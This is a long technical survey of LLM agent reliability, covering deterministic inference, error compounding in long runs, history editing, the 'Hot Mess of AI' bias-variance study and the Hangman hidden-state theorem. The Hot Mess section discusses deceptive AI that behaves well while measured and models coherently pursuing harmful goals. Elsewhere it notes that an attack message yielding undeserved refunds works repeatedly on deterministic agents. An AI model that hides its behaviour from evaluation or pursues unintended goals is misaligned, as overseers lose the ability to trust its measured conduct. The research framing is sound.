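holds bit for bit, for every request x and every two batches B and B′ that contain it, on the same hardware and software. With batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 of the company's test replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, which is 61.5% longer.

Later work on SGLang, another open-source serving program, reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the three versions of one key operation. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

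LMSYS also made random sampling repeatable. The software adds Gumbel-distributed noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. The noise comes from a formula that uses the request's own seed, so other requests in the batch can't affect it. An operator can therefore reproduce any run even at a temperature of 1.

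Batch invariance has to hold for every operation that affects the output, and a faster replacement for one of them can break it. AI agents now write many such replacements for GPUs. Bao and colleagues found that 19 of the 83 published examples they examined, all of which batch invariance applies to, violated it. Ordinary correctness tests can miss this because they only require the result to be close to a reference. When they added checks for batch invariance to the agents' own testing, the share of new operations that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the operations kept 91.8% of their speed advantage.

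### Checking tokens after the fact

Gond and colleagues' main objection to batch invariance is that it slows every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. In their test, a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch in deterministic mode, and output fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 in the same case.

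LLM-42 uses verified speculation, in which the server first generates a stretch of tokens at full speed, in whatever batches are convenient. The same model then processes that stretch again in a single pass of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if needed. The fixed size makes the chip add numbers in the same order every time, so the second pass gives a repeatable answer. Where the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. At the first disagreement, it keeps the second pass's token, discards the fast pass's later tokens and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored from the fast pass with those from the second, because rounding differences in the stored results could affect later tokens.

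Checking longer stretches is more efficient per token, but a disagreement then wastes more work. The server recomputed about 7% of tokens with 32-token stretches and about 46% with 256-token stretches. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in the same pass.

SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput by 24–36% in tests with 4,096 requests each. Even when every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower. Its advantage is larger when few requests must be repeatable. At 12 requests per second, the median reply took 2.15 seconds with no guarantee of repeatability, 2.21 seconds with LLM-42 when 2% of requests had to be repeatable, and 4.64 seconds with SGLang's deterministic mode.

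These speed measurements cover only Llama-3.1-8B, although Gond and colleagues confirmed that the method gives repeatable output on several other models. The prototype also can't reuse the stored processing of earlier turns. This matters for agents because their input contains a growing history that is mostly the same from one call to the next. The benchmarks used separate requests, so they don't show how much this would slow a sixty-step run.

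### What an operator can switch on

vLLM now offers batch invariance as a single setting. The feature is still in beta and may reduce speed, according to vLLM's current documentation page, *Batch Invariance*. An earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series chips. The current list adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The guarantee can still fail in particular set-ups. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that generates the same text in two ways with the setting on and checks that the results match. The test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips but passed on other hardware.

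All of this requires control of the server, which a shop that rents a model from a provider generally doesn't have. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove this kind of variation from a hosted service. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offers a seed and a "fingerprint" that identifies the system configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" output. The shop therefore has to accept some numerical noise. The provider could remove it without changing the model's weights, if enough customers were willing to pay for the slower service.

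### From a changed token to a changed action

Suppose an agent repeats a 60-step run, and each step has a 1% chance of differing from the original if everything before it matched. The chance that the whole run matches is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If each step is 200 tokens long, a 1% chance per step is roughly one changed token in 20,000. For 95% of such runs to match, the chance per step would have to fall to about 0.085%.

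If the changed token affects only the wording, the agent still takes the same action, but if it changes which tool the agent calls, the agent receives a different observation and every later input is different.

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter the loop and add a final layer for the consequences. The table applies their scheme to the kettle case.

| Layer | What might vary | How to control or replay it |
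|---|---|---|
| Token choice | The decoder draws "escalate" instead of "look up" | Fix the model, input, decoder settings and seed |
| Model computation and serving | Other users' requests change the batch and so the scores | Control the server's arithmetic, batching and software versions |
| Building the input | The harness retrieves another paragraph of the returns policy | Save the finished input and reuse it |
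| Parsing and orchestration | A reply fails a format check, so the harness asks again | Fix the parser, the rules and the time limits |
| Tools and environment | The database now lists the kettle as returned | Use a snapshot or recorded tool results |
| Business outcome | The customer gets store credit instead of €64 | No direct control; trace and measure whole runs |

Replaying recorded tool results takes little computation and removes variation in what the tools return, which neither a seed nor batch-invariant arithmetic can remove. But a recording contains results only for the queries the agent made the first time. If the agent looks up the delivery date in the new run where it looked up the price in the old one, the harness has no recorded result to return. Recordings also can't make an agent in real use repeatable, because it needs current information, such as when it has to check on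 Friday whether the shop sent a refund on Thursday.

For a working agent, it may be cheaper to let runs differ and check the result before it takes effect. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose this for software development. The operator decides in advance which properties of a result y matter, written π(y), and treats two results as equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). For a refund, these properties might be the order number, the amount and the approval. The agent can take any route, but its result becomes final only after passing a fixed check on those properties.

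Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't make outcomes repeatable. If the shop's rules allow both a refund and store credit, two customers with identical cracked kettles can each get a valid but different remedy. Stricter rules would fix that. Mandl and colleagues also cite a study by Dhage of agents doing regulated tasks. Checking only the output had mixed effects on repeatability, and most configurations became fully repeatable only when the software also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent used any tools.

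### Repeatability and coherence

An agent that always gives the same output for the same input can still contradict itself when the input changes. Suppose the message "My kettle arrived cracked" produces the scores of 2.0 for "refund" and 1.5 for "credit", and adding the word "please" changes them to 1.7 and 1.8. With greedy decoding, the agent refunds every customer who leaves out "please" and gives store credit to every customer who includes it, even though the word should not affect the decision.

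Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of small changes in wording. At temperature 1, the extra word would lower the share of refunds from 62% to about 48%, but under greedy decoding the same small change in scores would lower it from 100% to 0%. Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording of a prompt often failed when the researchers reworded it, reordered its parts or added noise. Removing this sensitivity takes a different fix, such as training the model to treat reworded prompts alike.

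The agent can also still contradict itself over time. Friday's input differs from Tuesday's, if only because it contains more messages, so repeatable arithmetic doesn't ensure that the agent will keep a promise it made on Tuesday. Repeatability can also help attackers. As Joshi and colleagues point out, an attack that works once on a deterministic system will work every time. A customer who found a message that produced an undeserved refund could share that message with others.

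### The case for keeping some randomness

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic inference "kills" useful properties of language models. They regard a model as a distribution over possible answers, of which greedy decoding reveals only one. Their best example is self-consistency, a method that randomly samples several solutions to the same problem and picks the most common answer. They cite earlier work in which this greatly improved results on school mathematics problems. Greedy decoding would produce the same solution every time, so repeated attempts would be pointless.

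Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, needs randomness too. If the model responds to a task the same way every time, it never tries other approaches that might earn a higher reward. Randomness can also help an agent after training, for instance when it no longer has a record of which of two situations it is in and no single action suits both.

These arguments against greedy decoding are not reasons to keep numerical noise. With LMSYS's seeded sampling, an operator can use ten seeds to get ten different attempts and reproduce each one later. Repeatable arithmetic also helps reinforcement learning. If the server that generates the attempts rounds differently from the software that trains the model, the model in effect learns from the behaviour of a slightly different model. According to the forum summary, removing this mismatch prevented a collapse in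 rewards in Thinking Machines' experiments.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that tests with greedy decoding underestimate rare failures. This matters most when the tests and the live service use different settings. Hydari and Iqbal's support agent refuses about 2% of requests at temperature 1 and none under greedy decoding. A company that tested it with greedy decoding but ran it at temperature 1 would see no refusals until customers encountered them. Even at temperature 1, ten test runs would include no refusals about 83% of the time.

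## How errors and variance accumulate over long runs

Errors compound over a long run in the same way as changed tokens. If each step succeeds with probability p and every step has to succeed, the agent completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the horizon length H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

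H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If half of runs have to succeed (s = 0.5), an agent with 99% step accuracy can run for about 69 steps and one with 99.9% for about 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy therefore makes the run about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. METR, which rates tasks by how long they take people, found in 2025 that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A 50% success rate is too low for a shop, however. If 90% of runs have to succeed, 99% step accuracy allows only about 10 steps and 99.9% about 105.

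The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never corrects an error. If an agent with 99% step accuracy notices and undoes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The agent then has even odds of completing 693 steps without a lasting error, instead of 69. Correction helps only with errors that the agent can undo. An agent that looks up the wrong order can look again, but one that sends €64 to the wrong customer may never get it back.

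Real agents finish some runs despite making errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The formula predicts zero for the last group, so some errors evidently don't prevent completion. Partial recovery was no better than none, perhaps because one remaining error is enough to make a run fail. The comparison can't show how much recovery itself helped, because agents are probably more likely both to recover from errors and to finish when the task is easy.

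Agents also miss errors that they have the evidence to correct. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of 95 failed multi-agent runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. These findings rely on annotations by a language model, and they cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents catch their errors.

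### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

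Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To separate the effect of the growing input from the effect of the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen error rate. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, which shows that length had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history.

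The second effect, called self-conditioning, is that a model makes more errors when its history already contains some. This may happen because the model is trained to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a series of bad sums is another bad sum. Larger models were more accurate over long runs, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

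Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they stop counting at the first mistake, and the history contains no mistakes before then. It matters when the agent could still recover, because it lowers accuracy after a mistake, when the agent needs to repair it.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of entirely wrong answers as with a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards them for right answers rather than likely continuations, or because they no longer have access to their earlier reasoning and work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly, and prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

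Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one turn. Sinha and colleagues tested how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while no model that answered without reasoning got past six. By the formula, 80% success over 2,176 steps requires a step accuracy of 99.99%. But a model can add numbers in any order, so a sum is an easier test than a chain of dependent actions. Real tasks also have more ways to go wrong and often more than one correct plan.

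A written record of progress may help too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models counted accurately when they wrote the counter out, whereas models in a study by Pai and Xian lost track of the round number, which they had to follow implicitly.

### Whether to delete a recorded mistake

Errors left in the history can cause new ones, but having the harness delete them can be worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this with small models. A record of a failed tool call made the model more likely to repeat the call, because the record contained the call's exact text. Deleting the record and trying again was the worst method tested, because it recreated the input that had produced the failure. The harness needs to change the input without showing the failed call again, for example by adding a note that an order number has too few digits.

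Deletion is riskier when the mistake has changed something outside the model. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a planning task, after the agents had saved a wrong value. The researchers edited the history but not the saved value, then let another model continue. That model got 66% of the remaining items right when a note identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was the same length but uninformative. It got 44% right when the edited history falsely showed that the agent had saved the correct value, compared with 50% when the history was unedited.

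The shop could make the same mistake if its agent refunded €46 instead of €64 and the harness changed the record to show €64. The next model call would not be able to tell from the record that €18 was still owed, whereas an accurate record would let it refund the difference. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that their two edits also differed in position and apparent author, so falsehood may not explain the whole gap. But a second experiment supports the view that falsehood matters. After a database change, they showed the next model either a success message or a failure message. The success message lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had not taken effect, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

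### Splitting error into bias and variance

So far, the question has been how often long runs fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether they fail in the same way each time. The answer bears on a debate about AI risk. A capable system that consistently pursues the wrong goal is a different danger from one that blunders unpredictably, which the study compares to an industrial accident. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, split a model's error into two parts:

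error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

Suppose the shop should refund the full price of the cracked kettle. In 100 runs, the agent recommends a full refund 72 times, half the price 16 times and nothing 12 times. On average it recommends 80% of the price, so its bias is 0.2 and its squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.12. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.75, so three quarters of the error comes from inconsistency.

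For multiple-choice questions, the study uses a version of the split for probabilities:

E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives the options in one run, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over runs. CE (cross-entropy) is the error, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. For coding, the study records which of a task's tests the agent's program passes in each run and applies the ordinary formula to these results.

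### What the Hot Mess study found

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Their tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software issues (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set. The variance on those questions is therefore broader than run-to-run variance, because it includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random token choice and numerical noise.

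The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the model reasoned about for longer, and on coding tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers inconsistent, a larger budget should have made them more inconsistent. It seems more likely that a run grows long when something has already gone wrong, or when the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers.

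The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on hard ones.

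The study also tested small models trained from scratch to imitate a simple optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. The function was bowl-shaped with four variables, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), and up to 50 times more curved in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths towards the bottom and trained models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next move as a string of digits. Each model then made 2,048 moves of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but as model size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance.

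Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the variance here has a different source than in the other experiments. The models used greedy decoding, so the same starting point should lead to the same path. The experiment measures how much the end point depends on the starting point, and a model could score badly even if it took the same path every time it was run from the same start.

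### Averaging answers and averaging actions

If errors come from variance, averaging several runs should reduce them. Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini by drawing 320 samples for each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32.

In the kettle example, averaging four independent recommendations lowers the variance from 0.12 to 0.03, the total error from 0.16 to 0.07, and error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.43. But averaging can't remove the bias. With very many runs, the average settles at 80% of the price, or €51.20, and every customer with a cracked kettle gets €12.80 too little. Taking the most common recommendation would work better here, because most runs recommend a full refund. This method fails when most runs are wrong in the same way, and in Sinha and colleagues'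 addition task it only marginally increased the length that models could handle.

The shop can average or vote across runs before an irreversible step if the runs only recommend what to do, because a recommendation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. If four runs each pay the customer, she receives €204.80 on average for a €64 kettle. Some actions can't be averaged, since there is no midpoint between refunding a customer and passing her to a human. An engineer can run four coding agents in separate copies of a project and keep the best result, but the shop can't take back an email the customer has already read. Hägele and colleagues accept that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, because such agents usually can't return to an earlier state.

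### From inconsistent answers to inconsistent goals

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal, though this prediction goes well beyond what they measured.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while both squared bias and variance fall. On the coding measure, if an agent's pass rate on a test is q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). These add up to 1 − q, and dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of q. When the pass rate improves from 0.5 to 0.9, squared bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and variance from 0.25 to 0.09, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

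*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, uses a more extreme case, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. RobertM sees no reason why such a model could not coherently pursue a harmful goal. One of the study's authors replied that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. But the study measured variation in answers, and answers can vary while the goal stays the same. The shop's agent may intend to follow the returns policy in every run and still misread the delivery date in some. A commenter on the post adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random.

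The measure can also miss a harmful goal. RobertM objects that a deceptive system might behave well while it is being measured. The author replies that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the test includes a situation where the system acts on its goal.

Another commenter makes a better case for the study's relevance. If AI systems became generally competent before they acquired the right goals, they would know which actions served their wrong goals and would fail consistently. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that competence doesn't come first. The evidence is weak, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and answers to science questions reveal little about goals.

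RobertM also thinks the paper exaggerates the effect of model size. In the Gemma3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and say the effect of length is their most robust finding. A commenter considers the length effect trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes. But those extra mistakes could have been consistent, and in the coding measure, a lower pass rate on a test lowers its error-incoherence.

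*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of long and short runs on the same question. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. The correlation would still hold, and an engineer could still treat an unusually long run as a warning, but this objection weakens the claim that the result reveals something about how models work.

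Even if the length effect is real, one ratio isn't enough to identify its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of information they had, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have everything they need and still choose badly. It proposes restoring the missing information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both steps would belong to the third kind. The post predicts that lost information explains most failures in long runs, but it reports no data. Drift from an assigned goal, covered in a later section, may be part of the same problem.

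The authors accepted some of the criticism. One author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another apologised for the original blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on its conference page still uses "incoherence".

### The argument that optimizers are rare

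Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons to expect longer runs to be less consistent, though they didn't test either. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by a rule, and very few dynamical systems optimize anything. Those that optimize a fixed function have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, just as a point picked at random in a square has zero probability of falling on a given line. In their blog post, they add that steady progress towards a goal often requires a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

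In a reply included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both, because training doesn't pick systems at random. The study's author agreed and said this was the point: developers have to work hard for any interesting property. In that form the argument is sound but shows little. Developers are already working hard to make agents finish long tasks, and the argument doesn't help predict whether reliable optimization or the right goal will come first. It also applies only to perfect optimizers. Systems that pursue a goal imperfectly correspond to a thin band around the line in the square, which has positive area, and they can still be useful or dangerous.

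Their other reason is that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This is true, but bias accumulates too. Suppose an agent keeps a running balance, and each entry adds an independent random error with a mean of one cent and a standard deviation of ten cents. After one entry, in squared euros, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01, so error-incoherence is 0.99. The variances of independent errors add up, so after 100 entries the variance is 1. The mean errors add up to €1, so the squared bias is also 1, and error-incoherence has fallen to 0.5. In this simple case, errors become more systematic as the run gets longer, which is the opposite of what the study found, so accumulation alone can't explain its result.

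Now suppose the agent compares its balance with the bank's before each entry and removes a fifth of the difference. After 100 entries, the squared bias is about 0.0025 and the variance about 0.028. Both are far smaller than without the check, but error-incoherence is 0.92 instead of 0.5. An engineer who looked only at error-incoherence would conclude that the check had made the agent worse.

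## Holding on to choices that are not in the transcript

An agent can check a running balance against the bank's record, but it has no such record for a choice it made silently. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter and tells the player whether each guessed letter is in the word. When a language model hosts, the transcript contains the blanks and the guesses but not the word. Unless something outside the transcript stores the word, the next model call has nothing to check a guess against.

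*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. The app displays a summary of the reasoning the model writes before it replies. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. A player who read only the replies would have noticed no problem. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played as if they had chosen a word. When the researchers asked, all three said they had no stored word, but the question was leading, so the two summaries are better evidence.

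The shop's agent can also make choices without stating them. Suppose it decides to offer up to €10 in vouchers to settle the kettle complaint, and opens with €5. If nothing records the €10 limit, the next model call may use a limit of €5 or €20.

### The twenty-questions example

The idea is older than today's agents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model that plays twenty questions and has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the model only has to make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Many objects therefore remain possible, and each answer rules some out. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all the answers it has given.

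Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating that last reply. If the model sometimes names a different object that also fits, it can't have settled on one at the start. This check works only with random sampling, because under greedy decoding the model would name the same object every time, whether or not it had chosen one earlier. Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an analogy for the many characters a model can simulate, and they say in a footnote that the shortcoming is easy to overcome. The agent could record the object in a hidden monologue, or write it in encoded form in the visible conversation.

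*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a numerical test of this idea on 17 models. The tester asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to n, then asks in separate trials whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model holds one number, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. If it holds none, the total should be near zero, according to the paper, because "no" is the more likely answer to each question. However, a total of 1 would not prove that the model holds a number, because a model that answers "yes" at random one time in ten for each of ten numbers would also have a total of 1.

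*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a more direct method. Its twenty-questions prompt introduces a special user who can ask for the index number of the model's current word. A tester who uses such a probe has to remove the answer from the history before the game continues. Otherwise the model can read its choice from the transcript, and the test can't show whether it would have kept that choice without a written record.

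### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues set out to prove that no model, however capable, can make up for the missing record. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, xₜ is the player's new message, yₜ is the reply, and π is the agent's policy, which may be random. In these tasks, the agent first picks a secret s from a set D. The rules then fix the correct reply to each message, written R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

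They want the agent to meet two conditions. The first, hidden-state consistency, requires that all the replies be correct for some fixed secret. The second, public underdetermination, requires that at least one other secret also fit the conversation until the rules of the game settle the answer. Their theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. The proof goes as follows, with a five-letter word as the example:

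1. The conversation shows five blanks, so "apple" and "tiger" both fit.
2. The player asks whether there is an A. The correct reply is "yes" if the word is "apple" and "no" if it is "tiger".
3. The agent receives the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of answering "yes" is the same in both.
4. To be consistent, it would have to answer "yes" with certainty in one case and "no" with certainty in the other, which is impossible.

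Random answers don't help. An agent that says "yes" half the time is wrong half the time in each case.

### Why the theorem needs another condition

An agent that always plays "apple" appears to be a counterexample. It needs no memory, because every call can start from the same word. It satisfies the first condition because its replies are always correct for one fixed secret, and the second because "tiger" also fits after it has shown five blanks. The proof compares a game in which the word is "apple" with one in which it is "tiger", but this agent never plays the second game.

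A more flexible agent could derive the word from the transcript by a fixed rule. For example, it could count the letters in the player's opening message and take the word at that position in a dictionary. The word then changes from game to game, and every later call can recompute it because the opening message stays in the transcript. The coded message in Shanahan and colleagues' footnote also works. The agent picks a word at random, writes it in scrambled form, and decodes it on each turn.

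With all these policies, two games with identical transcripts have identical secrets. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, that the secret can differ between runs whose transcripts are the same. With that condition, the proof works and also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" in a share q of the runs with a given transcript. An agent that answers "yes" with probability r is then right with probability

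qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The agent's chance of answering correctly can't exceed the larger of q and 1 − q. If half of the possible words contain an A and all are equally likely, the agent gives the wrong answer half the time whatever it does.

The extra condition is reasonable for a game that people play more than once. A player who has played against the "apple" agent before will win immediately, and one who knows the letter-counting rule can compute the word. The coded message stays secret only as long as the player can't decode it. But many tasks don't need a secret that varies. The shop, for example, can avoid the voucher problem by setting the same €10 limit for every customer.

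Real models partly behave like the "apple" agent. When Baldelli and colleagues collected the secrets that models revealed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b most often chose "planet" and the smaller gpt-oss-20b most often chose "python". When asked to pick a hidden illness, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B both strongly favoured sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease. A model with strong favourites can sometimes give consistent answers without storing anything, by picking the same favourite again.

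### The forked-dialogue experiment

Baldelli and colleagues tested agents on Hangman and on a simulated diagnosis, in which the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical trainee asks yes/no questions about symptoms. A simple program played the guesser. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked the agent to reveal its secret. In each of five others, it asked about a different candidate, either the revealed secret or one of four alternatives that also fitted the conversation. The agent passed if it said "yes" to the revealed secret and "no" to the other four, and had not already given the secret away. The researchers ran 50 episodes for each combination of agent, model and task.

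The plain models received only the conversation. Four other set-ups added a retrieval memory that saves facts from the conversation. Another returned all the model's earlier reasoning to it on every turn. The researchers' own agents had a private working memory, made up of notes they wrote for themselves. The user couldn't see these notes, and the harness returned them to the agent on every turn. In one version the model decided when to update the notes, and in the other the harness ran an update after every reply.

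The table shows the percentage of episodes passed, first for Hangman and then for diagnosis. The private-note rows cover agents that rewrote the whole note at each update.

| Set-up | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Best score of any retrieval memory | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| Earlier reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
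| Private notes, model decides when to update | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private notes, updated after every reply | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

The contents of the memories explain most of the pattern. In one game, the private notes recorded that the word was "planet", that the player had five lives left and which letters she had guessed. In another, a retrieval system called Mem0 saved that the player wanted to guess an "h" and that the game had six lives. Mem0 could not save the word because the word had never appeared in the conversation.

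Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval memories do no better than plain models. Most of the scores support this, but Mem0 raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 26% to 50% on the diagnosis task. Since Mem0 had no secret to return, it may have steered the model towards the same illness in every branch, much as a fixed rule would.

The study treats keeping all the earlier reasoning as an upper bound on performance, but gpt-oss-120b did better with private notes on both tasks. The notes usually took under 100 tokens, while the retained reasoning took about ten times as many. The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, did best with simpler updates. Its Hangman score fell from 76% when it rewrote its notes to 30% when it had to patch them with precise edits.

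Qwen3-32B still failed most episodes of the diagnosis task when it had a private memory. It passed 10–20% of episodes across the six versions of private notes and 16% with its earlier reasoning, compared with 12% for the plain model. It can write down a secret and use it, as its 92% on Hangman shows. On the diagnosis task, though, it tended to name the illness in its visible replies, which counts as a failure even if the agent remembers the illness. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for openness and helpfulness is responsible, but they didn't test this.

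The other models failed differently. Without a stored secret, gpt-oss-20b usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another branch, while gpt-oss-120b often answered "yes" to several words in the same game of Hangman.

The main result held when the researchers forked gpt-oss-120b's Hangman games after two, four, six or eight turns. The model passed 96–98% of the time with private notes, 94–100% with its earlier reasoning, and 8–18% without any memory. The set-up with earlier reasoning had scored 82% in the main experiment, so gaps of about ten points between methods may be due to chance. The score also doesn't cover replies before the fork, so an agent that has "planet" in its notes but has told the player there is no N can still pass. Once the secret is in a file, a program can easily test for that error by comparing every reply with the word.

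### Which interfaces keep reasoning between turns

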